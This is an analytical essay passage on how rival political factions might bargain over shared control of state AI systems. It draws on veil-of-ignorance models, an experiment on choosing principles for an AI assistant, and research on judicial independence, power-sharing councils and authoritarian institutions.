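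Forethought's example is about countries, though Forethought says the reasoning could also apply to companies, coalitions and other groups. The example assumes that both sides agree on the odds and realise that one of them will dominate without a deal. Rival factions may do neither, and the gains from a deal tend to shrink as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

### Three factions with different odds

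The table below applies the same payoffs to the opening case, with invented odds. The head of government's circle has a 50 per cent chance of winning sole command, the party wing 30 per cent and the security service 20 per cent. The winner gets 10,000 units and each loser gets 1. Each of the last three columns shows the factions' certainty equivalents under a different attitude to risk. A risk-neutral faction cares only about its average outcome.

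| Faction | Chance of winning | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government's circle | 0.5 | 100 | 2,550 | 5,000.5 |
| Party wing | 0.3 | 16 | 942 | 3,000.7 |
| Security service | 0.2 | 6 | 433 | 2,000.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 122 | 3,925 | 10,002 |
| Surplus out of 10,000 | | 9,878 | 6,075 | −2 |

With logarithmic or square-root utility, all three factions would accept an equal third of the total, and there is plenty left to bargain over. If they are risk-neutral, no deal is possible. The shortfall of two units equals what the two losers would keep after a fight. Uncertainty about who will win is the same in every column, so the factions' dislike of risk must be what makes them share.

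Risk-neutral factions might still agree if fighting destroyed value. If the struggle reduced the winner's prize to 9,000 units, the three certainty equivalents would add up to 9,002, leaving a surplus of about 1,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that if cooperation makes the total much larger, a smaller fraction of it may be worth more than a rival could expect from competing.

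Factions may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose the head of government's circle likes gambling, with utility that rises as the square of the amount, while the other two factions have logarithmic utility. The circle then values its even chance of winning all 10,000 units at 7,071 units. A deal is still possible, but it must give the circle at least 71 per cent of the total. If the party wing likes gambling as well, the two would together demand more than 12,500 units, so no deal could satisfy both.

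With three factions, two can also join forces against the third. Suppose the circle and the party wing consider doing this and splitting the prize, with each falling to 1 unit if they lose. If both have logarithmic utility, they would prefer this to an equal three-way split only if their joint chance of winning were above 95 per cent. A risk-neutral pair would prefer it at any chance above 67 per cent. The security service might still secure a share by accepting less than a third.

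Economists' index of relative risk aversion is 0 for a risk-neutral person, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that most people's index is above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, a faction with an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 would settle for about five units for certain.

Shared control would look very attractive to faction leaders if they thought about power the way ordinary people think about wealth, but leaders may differ from ordinary people, and power may differ from wealth. A second fortune adds little to a rich person's comfort, while going from half control of a government to full control removes the only people who can block a leader's decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how much faction leaders value that step.

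### Shares of command have to become votes or vetoes

Factions can't split an order in any proportion they like, as they can with resources. A drone, for example, either flies or stays on the ground. To share command, the factions have to turn their shares into something else, which may change what the shares are worth.

Suppose the factions set up the council from the opening case, with one seat each and decisions by majority. Any two factions can then use the system against the third. If each faction thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being the permanent outsider, its seat gives it a two-in-three chance of 5,000 units and otherwise 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, the seat is worth about 292 units, far less than the 3,333 from an equal split, but all three factions would still prefer it to fighting. With square-root utility, however, the seat is worth about 2,250 units, and the head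 of government's circle, which values its chance of winning at 2,550, would rather fight.

Uneven bargains are even harder to express in votes. A faction that insists on 71 per cent of the total can't simply take 71 per cent of the seats, because majority rule would then give it sole control.

Vetoes could work better. The circle might direct the system day to day, while the party wing could block its use in leadership contests and the security service could block its use against serving officers. Control would be shared only over those uses, but they may be the ones the weaker factions fear most. The drawback, which Buchanan and Tullock identified, is that a faction whose consent is essential can demand something in return. If the circle needs approval for an urgent operation, the security service might ask for a bigger budget.

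The factions could also take turns. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* compares elections to a repeated coin toss in which the winner takes more than half of the pie and the loser gets the rest. The losers accept the result and the winners allow another toss because both expect to take turns. This may be a reasonable way to share a presidency, but it would be dangerous for state AI if the first faction to hold the system could use it to deny the others their turn.

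### Factions that want everything

All these bargains depend on half the power being worth something. A party wing that wants to remake the whole country may believe it can achieve nothing while its rivals have a veto. It would then prefer a 30 per cent chance of sole command to any guaranteed share, and no deal would be possible however cautious its rivals were.

Most ideological factions are probably less extreme. Forethought suggests that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more nearly in proportion to the amount, which would make them close to risk-neutral. It shows that they can still strike deals with cautious people. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob each expect 100 units if future resources are plentiful and 10 if they aren't, with even odds. Annie is risk-neutral and values this at 55 units. Bob has logarithmic utility and values it at about 32. If Bob pays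 Annie 30 units in the good case and she pays him 8 in the bad one, her valuation rises to 66 and his to about 35.5.

A zealous faction and a frightened one might both gain from a similar bargain that gave the zealous faction most of the control and guaranteed the frightened one's safety. The agreement would be voluntary, and it would leave the zealous faction in charge of most questions.

The same problem arises in philosophy with Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls supposed that people behind the veil know only that they all want "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which are useful whatever their aims in life turn out to be. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the veil needs these goods to be neutral but cannot make them so. A council seat isn't neutral either, because it is much more valuable to a faction that mainly wants protection than to one that considers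 compromise with its rivals a betrayal.

### What the factions already know

Forethought acknowledges that real parties are behind only a partial veil of ignorance. Factions have some idea of their odds, and they also know how well they would survive defeat. Suppose the security service would keep 1,000 units if it lost, because any new ruler would need its officers. An even chance of winning 10,000 would then be worth about 3,160 units to it, compared with 100 for a faction that would keep only 1. The service could demand a much larger share than that faction, even though its chance of winning was no better.

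Factions can also guess what the council will decide first. Buchanan and Tullock list the conditions under which a person would support rules that favour her own interests. For instance, she must be able to predict which issues will come up and how a neutral rule would settle them. A security service could easily meet those conditions if it knows that the council's first task is to limit surveillance.

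In their account, the requirement that everyone agree to the constitution prevents biased rules, because people whom the bias would harm can refuse. This protects a faction only if the others need its agreement. Minor factions and the public may have no part in making the deal, and the three large groups' partial ignorance does not protect them.

### An early deal may be a bad one

Early bargains have a drawback even if they work as intended. Forethought's main worry is that people will make enormous commitments before they understand what they are giving up. It cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich.

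The factions negotiating over state AI could be similarly unequal in what they know. If the security service employs most of the engineers, it will know better than the others which powers are worth having. The party wing might trade its say over software updates for control of police patrols, and realize too late that the faction in charge of updates can use them to control the patrols.

Forethought considers safeguards such as limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel a deal if a party seriously misjudged it, given what it could have known at the time. A deal could also cover a fixed period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

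For state AI, a review would also let the council admit factions that did not exist when the deal was made. But if one faction has become much stronger by then, it will demand better terms, and all the factions may spend the years before the review competing for position. The easier a deal is to reopen, the less it protects a faction that has grown weak. Forethought nevertheless favours making some early deals possible. It considers power-sharing between major countries the most promising kind of early deal, and also the hardest to achieve.

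### An experiment with an AI and some trees

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose different rules for an AI when they are behind a veil. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were really bots. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, and the researchers told participants that their bonus depended on their harvest. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in deciding which players to help. It could help the worst-off, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

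| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, planned in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
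| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. Studies 2 and 3 were much larger than the others, so they probably give the best estimate of the effect's size.

Study 5 is some evidence against the view that people share because they dislike risk. Its participants saw no verbal descriptions, but they still saw bar charts of what each principle would give each player, which is all a risk-averse person needs to choose. The effect was no longer significant, though a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

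Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness matters more than risk. In study 1, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call it fair. But if the conclusion is right, it weakens the case for expecting factions to behave the same way, because a security chief may dislike risk as much as anyone but is probably less inclined to be fair to his rivals.

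Elite bargaining differs from the game in more basic ways. Participants didn't bargain, but each chose alone and anonymously for the whole group. The AI could only help people, and nobody could seize it. All five studies recruited only people living in the United Kingdom, and the sum at stake in the basic version was £1.50. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether choices change when one party seems to own the AI from the start, which would be closer to the position of a faction already in command. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* also quotes the researchers calling for tests with other uses of AI and in other parts of the world.

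Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new human participants. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reran an older veil experiment on income distribution with AI agents instead of people. The agents' choices varied with the language model they ran on, so they are a poor substitute for human participants, let alone politicians.

The most relevant result came after the veil was lifted, when participants were each given a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some of those who had first chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field from the start. Choosing behind the veil seems to have made people more likely to keep to their choice. Even so, about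 a third of the veil group switched, and the new round was purely hypothetical.

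## Insecure leaders may want obedient institutions instead

A leader who fears losing next year's election can use an obedient court to win it. So fear of losing, which is a reason to accept limits in both insurance theory and the case for early bargains, can also be a reason to refuse them. In the earlier arithmetic, a faction that could use state AI to stay in power sometimes did better by refusing limits. The political scientist Maria Popova argues that leaders in much of the world make this choice, so courts become less independent as leaders become less secure.

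### Strategic pressure

Popova (2012), in *Judges and Politicians*, calls this the theory of strategic pressure. It applies to countries between settled democracy and settled dictatorship. Their elections are competitive, but nobody can be sure that the next one will take place or that the winner will take office.

In such a country, a leader who is far ahead has little reason to care how a district judge rules on one candidate's registration, but in a close race the ruling may matter a great deal. Judges can strike an opponent off the ballot, jail the businessman who finances him, or uphold a mayor's refusal to let the opposition hold a rally. An established party can survive such rulings because it has many donors and branches, while a new party may rely on a single rich backer, newspaper and famous name.

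Competition also makes more cases political. A threatened government may pressure the judge in an ordinary commercial dispute because one of the companies funds the opposition. As more judges come under pressure, they find it harder to resist together, and a judge who resists alone takes all the punishment. Popova therefore expects judges to desert a failing government (strategic defection) less often in district courts than in supreme courts.

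A weak government can apply this pressure as easily as a strong one. It needs a majority to pass a law curbing the courts, but it can withhold a judge's benefits or send the tax police to his door without anyone's agreement.

Popova agrees that protection from prosecution would be valuable to leaders in these countries. But to seek it through an independent court, they must expect a long career in politics and trust their successors to leave the court alone. Leaders who deeply distrust one another and think each election may be the last have little reason to do either. Compromising material on the opposition may also be a substitute for the court, since a leader who has enough of it can threaten to publish it if a new government prosecutes. State AI with access to everyone's messages would be very good at collecting such material, so a faction that captured the system might be able to protect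 itself without an independent court.

A leader can also strengthen one court while pressuring another. Popova points out that most research on insurance concerns constitutional courts, whose rulings bind future governments, whereas a leader can use an ordinary trial to ruin an opponent right away. Control of state AI could be split in the same way. The head of government's circle could let a council write the general rules on surveillance and still choose for itself whose phones the system searches.

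### Russia and Ukraine

Popova's book *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* analyses 1,000 decisions by lower courts in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004. Her article *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* focuses on disputes over who could stand for parliament. She found that courts were less independent in Ukraine, although its elections were more competitive and insurance theory therefore predicts more independent courts there. Politics influenced judges in both countries, but Ukraine's incumbents put more pressure on them and obtained more favourable rulings.

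Her study has the advantage of using judges' decisions in ordinary cases, while many studies rely on experts' impressions of a whole country. But it compares only two countries, and they differed in more than how close their elections were. Russia's judges also had better formal protection from politicians, and the book's chapter *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts* acknowledges that this difference alone would predict the same ranking.

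More independent courts did not make Russian politics freer. Popova describes how Vladimir Putin's government, secure after the 2003 elections, effectively eliminated two liberal parties before the 2007 vote by changing the rules for registering parties, so it didn't need to fight them through the courts. A faction may likewise leave state AI to a council because it has other ways to deal with its rivals, and it could take the system back once those stopped working.

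In a later essay on Russia, Popova expects that if Putin's regime weakens, it will use the courts more against dissidents and against competitors inside the ruling coalition. This prediction is untested, but it is closer to the opening case than the evidence from elections is, because it concerns rival factions within one elite.

### Presidents who fear removal

Leaders may also fear that congress or protesters will force them out between elections. *Insecure Institutions* (Helmke, Jeong and Kim, 2022) examines this threat in 18 Latin American countries after their return to democracy. Courts can influence whether a hostile legislature succeeds in removing a president, which gives a threatened president a reason to get control of the judges first. Attacks on courts were more common where earlier presidencies had ended in crisis or come close to it, where presidents had more formal power,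 and where there were more protests against the government.

The appendix gives results for 454 observations. When Helmke and colleagues consider one factor at a time, a one-unit rise in their measure of protests is associated with 26 per cent higher odds of a judicial crisis, and a one-unit rise in their measure of past presidential crises with 47 per cent higher odds. Once they add control variables and allow for unexplained differences between countries, past crises are significant only at the 10 per cent level in the full sample, and protests are not significant.

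Attacks on courts may also cause protests, so the researchers use world commodity prices as an instrument for protests, since countries whose exports fetch higher prices have fewer of them. The link is rather weak in the full sample, with an F-statistic of about 7, where economists usually want at least 10. The appendix lists what the protests were about under 15 administrations, and in two of them, those of Lucio Gutiérrez in Ecuador and Alberto Fujimori in Peru, the judicial crisis was one of the causes.

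Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, describes how opposition deputies tried and failed to impeach President Gutiérrez of Ecuador in 2004. He and his allies in Congress then dismissed 27 of the Supreme Court's 31 judges and installed their own. He packed the court to save his presidency, but this probably led to his removal. When the new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, people rioted, and Congress removed him from office.

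Indonesia's leaders responded to a similar threat by creating a stronger court. The national assembly removed President Abdurrahman Wahid in 2001 and replaced him with Megawati Soekarnoputri. Her party was the largest in the lower house but held only 154 of its 462 seats, so the assembly could easily have removed her too. According to *Refining Political Insurance* (Dramanda, 2025), her party therefore proposed making impeachment harder and giving a new constitutional court a role in it. Under the resulting amendment, the assembly can remove a president only for breaking the law, and the court must first judge the allegation.

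Dramanda calls this insurance, though a rising elite took it out rather than a declining one. The case also fits the idea that insecure leaders want institutions that help them survive, because the court immediately made Megawati harder to remove. For state AI, this suggests offering the incumbent some protection from the first day. A council that could stop the security service from using the army's drones against the head of government might appeal even to a leader focused on the short term.

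### Institutions that favour the people leaving

A leader who can't avoid defeat can still leave behind an institution that keeps favouring the losing side, instead of a neutral one. The legal scholar Ran Hirschl argued in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa, that elites who are losing control of elected bodies move important decisions to courts that share their outlook. He called this hegemonic preservation. South Africa's white government, for example, had long rejected a bill of rights but came to favour one as majority rule approached.

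Hirschl's theory predicts much the same timing as insurance theory, because in both a ruling group empowers judges when it expects to lose power. Insurance works best with judges who will protect whoever is out of power, since a rival can also accept them. But in Hirschl's theory the elite wants to preserve its own position, so it needs judges who will keep ruling its way.

It is hard to tell from a reform whether its makers wanted independent institutions or obedient ones. *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* (Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) examines when about 4,000 judges left the region's highest courts between 1900 and 2021. Reforms that gave courts more power also produced vacancies, because judges resigned or the court grew, and the reformers could fill them with loyalists. Mexico's 1994 reform, which replaced the entire bench, followed this pattern. Moving state AI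 to a council could give an outgoing government a similar chance to install loyalists if it chose the new engineers and contractors.

The political scientist Terry Moe made a related argument about the United States, where a group in power can create a government agency but its opponents may soon control it. The group therefore writes detailed rules into law, hires professionals who will defend their own autonomy, and limits oversight by politicians. These restrictions constrain its successors but also make the agency clumsy. According to Moe, groups therefore choose designs they would never accept on technical grounds.

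De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objects that Moe treats uncertainty as the same for everyone. In De Figueiredo's model, two groups compete repeatedly for power, and each winner runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap the other's. A group can also insulate its programme when it first takes office, which makes the programme permanent but less valuable.

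Suppose a programme is worth 100 units a year to a group when it runs alone, each group gets 60 if both programmes run, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. If each group wins half the time, each needs 55 units from coexistence to leave the other's programme alone. Each gets 60, so a truce can last unless groups can insulate their programmes with little loss. If one group wins 80 per cent of the time, it needs 82 units, so it will scrap its rival's programme whenever it can.

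The weaker group then has good reason to insulate its policies. If its rival doesn't insulate, the weaker group will give up as much as 61 per cent of its programme's value to do so, whereas the stronger group would give up at most 12 per cent. De Figueiredo concludes that groups with poor electoral prospects are the most likely to insulate their policies, and that evenly matched groups find it easiest to cooperate. His result supports part of the case for shared control, but it is also a reason to be suspicious when a faction that rarely governs offers to put something beyond political control.

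### The old government's aims inside the machine

None of these scholars discusses AI, but a departing faction could do something similar with it. Suppose a head of government and their allies expect to lose power next year. Before leaving, they could decide which movements the intelligence system classifies as extremist, which claimants the benefits system treats as cheats by default, and how the army's system determines whether an order is constitutional. They could then hand control of these systems to a council and describe them as neutral.

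Somebody has to decide which orders a state AI system counts as unlawful, and a faction that is about to lose power has a strong interest in deciding alone. Definitions written by that faction would be harder to object to than a secret instruction to obey its inner circle, because the new government could read every line and find only definitions. The new government would be in command, yet under those definitions the system would keep watching its supporters or refusing its orders.

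Insulation may also have fewer drawbacks with AI. It burdens Moe's agencies with delay and paperwork, but a biased definition of extremism needn't make a system any slower. In de Figueiredo's model, both groups insulate if the drawbacks are small enough, so even dominant factions might insulate state AI. But his model assumes that insulation is permanent, while a new government might be able to change the definitions in an afternoon.

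The departing circle would therefore want a rule requiring every faction's consent to change the system. Factions that honestly feared surveillance might want the same rule, so support for it is weak evidence of motive. It matters more whether the other factions helped write the definitions, and did so before anyone knew who would be leaving. If the new government suspects that the definitions favour its predecessor, it may scrap the whole system, including the parts that would have protected both sides.

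### Does competition help courts or hurt them?

Aydın tested Popova's idea across 97 countries that she counts as democracies, using averages for 2000 to 2008. She measured judicial independence with a survey of experts, who rated their own country's courts from 0 to 10. She measured competition with the same seat gap as Ginsburg, where a narrower gap means more competition. Her measure of the level of democracy was Freedom House's civil liberties ratings, without the parts on courts and elections, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

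The effect of competition depended on the level of democracy. In an advanced democracy with a score of 0.9, predicted independence rises from about 4 to 7 as competition goes from its lowest to its highest level. In a weak democracy with a score of 0.2, it falls from about 6 to 2. The positive effect is statistically significant for scores above about 0.8 and the negative effect for scores below about 0.3, with no clear effect in between. Aydın found the same pattern with other measures of competition and democracy.

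Few countries in her data resemble the weak democracy with little competition that scores so high in the model. The average democracy score was 0.716, and only 13 of the 97 countries scored below 0.5 on competition. She also compares countries with one another instead of following each as its politics changed, and she acknowledges that independent courts might themselves affect competition.

A more serious objection is that some of these countries were hardly democracies. Epperly re-examined the result in 2018 and found that it came largely from counting electoral autocracies as democracies. Electoral autocracies hold elections but don't give the opposition a fair chance. Cameroon, where Paul Biya had been president since 1982, has the lowest democracy score in Aydın's sample. One of her two main illustrations is Pakistan under Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup.

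If Epperly is right, insurance theory holds up better among democracies than Aydın concluded. That is less reassuring for state AI, because struggles between factions are especially important in electoral autocracies, where competition seemed to harm the courts. Davis did find that courts in autocracies were slightly more independent where leaders faced more danger, but the measure of danger was poor. Neither view has strong statistical support in electoral autocracies, where the question matters most.

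### When factions fear the insurer

According to the 85-country study, the prediction may reverse even among democracies when rivals see each other as existential threats and the court as partisan. An independent court then looks like part of the threat. The study's example is the United States, where some Democrats argue that the Supreme Court blocks left-wing policies and makes it harder for the left to win through its rulings on campaign finance, electoral districts and voting. A party that believes this has little reason to protect the court's independence, even if it is likely to lose the next election.

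The earlier numbers can illustrate how this would work for state AI. A defeated faction lost 100 units, a fair council would reduce that loss by 50, and the premium was 20. Suppose the council might secretly belong to the rival. If it did, a defeated faction would lose 50 units more than it would with no council, because the rival could present its revenge as a lawful joint decision.

If the faction puts the chance of a hostile council at 40 per cent, the council saves it 10 units on average after a defeat, and it should accept limits only if its chance of losing power is above 67 per cent. If AI makes the gains and losses from defeat four times as large, the average saving rises to 40 units and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. But a faction that puts the chance of a hostile council at 60 per cent expects to lose 10 units after a defeat from having a council. Quadrupling the stakes raises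 that loss to 40 units, and the faction would not agree to limits however high its risk of defeat.

Higher stakes therefore make a council more attractive to factions that trust it and more frightening to those that don't. This is an inference from an illustration, and nobody has measured how much factions would trust such a council. They might trust it less than a court, because a secretly captured AI system is harder to spot than a biased ruling. Two factions could each suspect that the other controls the council, and both would then refuse a deal that might have protected them equally.

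### Leaders who expect to stay

Even leaders who expect to stay in office sometimes support powerful courts. Whittington (2005) argues in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand* that a court can help a governing coalition do what it can't do, or would rather not do, by itself. This requires judges who often share the coalition's views and who can help it overcome an obstacle, such as a regional government, a law that earlier governments left behind, or a split among the coalition's own supporters.

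American federalism is his main example. By 2005 the US Supreme Court had struck down state and local policies in more than 1,100 cases and federal policies in just over 150. National politicians often approved of the rulings against states, because the court was imposing policies on the states that Washington had no power to impose directly. Friendly judges can also disappoint politicians. When President George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he more or less listed the parts he hoped the court would strike down, but it upheld most of the law.

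A dominant leader might favour an AI council for similar reasons. The council could order provincial governors to connect their police databases to the national system, or settle a dispute that would otherwise split the ruling party. But if the leader's allies held most of the seats, one faction would still have sole control. Control might become shared later if those allies stopped agreeing with the leader and kept their seats.

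Whittington's argument also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Insurance theory expects secure leaders to weaken courts, while Popova expects them to leave courts alone because they don't need them. If some secure leaders actively support courts because judges are useful, a country with a dominant party and a busy court could fit either Popova's account or Whittington's.

### What might reconcile the two views

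The insurance and strategic pressure explanations could each be right about different leaders, perhaps largely depending on how soon those leaders expect to lose power. Mexico's ruling party strengthened the Supreme Court more than two years before it lost its majority in the lower house and almost six years before it lost the presidency. Gutiérrez purged his court shortly after an attempt to impeach him. A leader who could lose office within weeks probably cares more about keeping it than about getting a fair trial years later.

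Helmke and colleagues come closest to testing this, because protests and past crises are signs that a president could fall at any time. But they don't compare these presidents with others who expected to lose a distant election. Aydın's measure of competition is the same whether the next election is a month or four years away.

It also matters whether obedience can still save the incumbent. A president who cannot evade a term limit gains little from a loyal court before leaving, and may need a fair one soon afterwards. The same would be true of a head of government who is sure to leave before a new AI system enters service. But a leader who already commands a system that can find plotters could use it to stay in power. Popova's theory depends on this point, since she argues that a few rulings can destroy a weak party but not an established one. Aydın tested it only indirectly. Her democracy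 score stands in for weak parties, a timid press and a public used to political interference, so her test can't separate their effects.

Finally, insurance requires both sides to regard the institution as neutral, or at least as no more hostile to them than to their rivals. Indonesia's designers tried to ensure this by letting the executive, the legislature and the judiciary each propose three of the court's nine judges. The 85-country study includes a warning about courts that one side sees as partisan, but doesn't test it. Surveys of public trust in judges can't test it either, because a bargain depends on what the rival leaders believe. Nobody appears to have measured whether governments strengthen courts more often when their opponents trust the same judges.

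## Sharing may last only while rivals can punish a ruler

A ruler can ignore a council that every faction trusts to be neutral if nobody can punish him for doing so. The fourth view of shared control therefore gives more weight to force than to uncertainty about who will win the next contest. None of the studies behind this view concerns AI, so applying them to AI is inference.

### What a council adds to the threat of rebellion

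Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, although such institutions can constrain a dictator. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik explain that few dictators control enough resources to govern alone. A dictator needs allies, and he attracts them by promising a share of the benefits of power, such as revenue, appointments or policies they like. He is then tempted to keep their share. The allies can't appeal to a higher authority, because any body able to enforce the deal would limit the power they and the dictator want to monopolise. They can punish him only by rebelling in favour of a challenger.

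In the formal model, rebellion is easier when the ruler holds little power himself. Suppose governing a country takes 60 per cent of the power in it. A ruler with 10 per cent needs allies who hold another 50, and he falls if two-fifths of them desert to a rival coalition. A ruler with 30 per cent needs allies who hold only another 30, and he falls only if two-thirds of them desert.

Each ally also has to guess what the others will do. Because plotting is secret, each hears a slightly different version of the challenger's offer, and joins only if it sounds better than a threshold, ρ(r + b). Here ρ is the fraction of allies who must desert for the rebellion to succeed, r is the punishment for joining a failed one, and b is what the ruler pays an ally who stays loyal. So a ruler can keep his allies by paying them more or threatening harsher punishment.

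Another difficulty for the allies is that only the ruler knows how much there is to share. He may pretend in a good year that there is nothing to hand out, as happens in bad years. To deter him from lying, the allies have to consider rebelling every time he says the money has run out, even when it has. A council that reviews the accounts and discusses major decisions lets them tell a real shortage from theft, so they can rebel only when he cheats. An honest ruler can then expect to stay in power longer, which gives him more to lose by cheating.

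Let s be the share of a good year's proceeds that the ruler owes his allies, g the chance that a year is good, and φ the chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds. Let δ be the weight the ruler gives next year compared with this one. He keeps the deal if

without a council: δ ≥ s / (s + φ(g − s))

with a council: δ ≥ s / (s + φg(1 − s))

When the allies' share is 30 per cent, half of all years are good and a rebellion would succeed half the time, a ruler without a council keeps the deal only if he values next year at least 75 per cent as much as this year. With a council, the threshold is 63 per cent. If the chance of a successful rebellion falls to 5 per cent, the thresholds rise to 97 per cent without a council and 94 per cent with one. If a rebellion has no chance of success, no ruler keeps the deal, however patient he is and however accurate the council's records are.

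A council over state AI might help in the same way. If its members could read a record of the system's orders, they wouldn't have to treat every secret operation as the beginning of a coup. But discovering an abuse would do them little good if they couldn't punish it.

### The Politburo, Mexico's generals and legislatures since 1950

Boix and Svolik compare two periods in the life of the Soviet Politburo, the committee that led the Communist Party. From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, it generally followed its own rules and made key decisions collectively. After the purges, Stalin was strong enough to rule alone. The formal rules stayed much the same, but he decided matters with a small group he picked himself, often late at night and without records. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the other leaders kept meeting without him about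 40 times a year, with fixed agendas and committees. Collective leadership returned after he died in 1953.

The same written rules evidently bound Stalin much less once nobody could remove him. The revival in the 1950s is harder to interpret, because his decline both made power more equal and made his succession uncertain. His associates may have been responding to either change.

Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. By the late 1920s, no general was strong enough to seize power easily. In 1929 Mexico's leader, Plutarco Calles, brought the main political groups into a single national party, the forerunner of the PRI. About a quarter of the army revolted when the party was founded, but the government easily crushed the revolt. Within a few years, Mexico was choosing its leaders by rules instead of coups. As in Moscow, rivals were fairly evenly matched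 and the future was uncertain.

No one can directly measure how power is divided inside dozens of dictatorships, so Boix and Svolik use indirect measures, such as how varied a country's exports are. They expect a ruler to need fewer allies if his country exports a single product, because he can easily control most of its wealth. In the working-paper version of their study, such a ruler has about a 1 in 28 chance of setting up a legislature in a given year, compared with 1 in 8 where exports are highly diversified. When the Cold War ended and many dictators lost a superpower's support, the chance in single-product economies rose from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. Oil exports, which ought to strengthen a ruler in the same way, had no significant effect.

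Dictators with legislatures stayed in office for an average of 8.5 years, and those without for 6.1. After controlling for other differences, Boix and Svolik estimate that having a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would be without one. This may overstate the effect, since a dictator who already feels safe from his colleagues may be more willing to allow a legislature. The end of the Cold War is also a rough measure of the balance of power, because foreign governments may have pressed dictators to hold elections when they withdrew support.

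### Sharing spoils and sharing power

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that many deals described as power-sharing only share spoils. A ruler shares power only if the deal would also leave him worse off if he broke it. Saudi Arabia, for example, gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no means of resisting if the government takes them away. By the same standard, a council on state AI that paid its members generously and let them comment on operations would not share power.

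Institutions can punish a ruler who stops sharing power. After the revolution of 1688, England's Parliament approved budgets one year at a time, and the old budget lapsed if Parliament refused a new one, so a king who fell out with Parliament could not finance his government. Courts can also restrain a ruler when ignoring them would scare off investors. But a ruler's promise to respect institutions is hard to believe when they are weak, which is when his rivals most need the promise. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. Sudan's military, for example, promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months and was still in power in 2022.

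Institutions can also be too strong for a ruler to accept. If a small concession helps his rivals extract the next one, he may give away far more than he intended, and a ruler who foresees this will refuse the first. The head of government's circle might let a council control the surveillance of ministers, but not if they expected the council to use that power to gain control of the drones.

Where institutions are weak, rivals need force to defend their share of power. A council can still help them, because members who meet regularly can agree on what counts as a breach and punish it together. A ruler can also give rivals control of force directly, by appointing one of them defence minister or letting former rebels keep their weapons.

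Meng and colleagues set out three conditions for a self-interested ruler to share power. The challenger must be able to punish him if he refuses. If he agrees, the challenger must be willing not to attack him. And the ruler must be willing to accept less money and less control.

Rivals can also punish a ruler without violence, by withholding resources. Medieval kings gave merchants seats in parliaments in return for taxes on trade, because mobile wealth was easy to hide. A faction without soldiers might have similar leverage over state AI if it supplied data or engineers essential to the system. It would lose that leverage once the system could run without them.

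The third condition can fail even if sharing would keep the ruler safe for life. He might rather take nearly everything for several years and then face a revolt than take much less over a long career. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) instead explains dictators' decisions as attempts to maximise their regime's chance of survival. If faction leaders think that way, they should be easier to persuade to share control.

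### Posts that make a rival dangerous

Mobutu Sese Seko made Zaire a one-party state, but the party was not independent of him and its members could not restrain him. His case was not unusual, since almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the founding leader's death or departure, according to Meng in *Accessing the State*. She argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. A vice president or defence minister, for example, gains resources and followers, and becomes the obvious person for others to rally behind if the leader cheats them.

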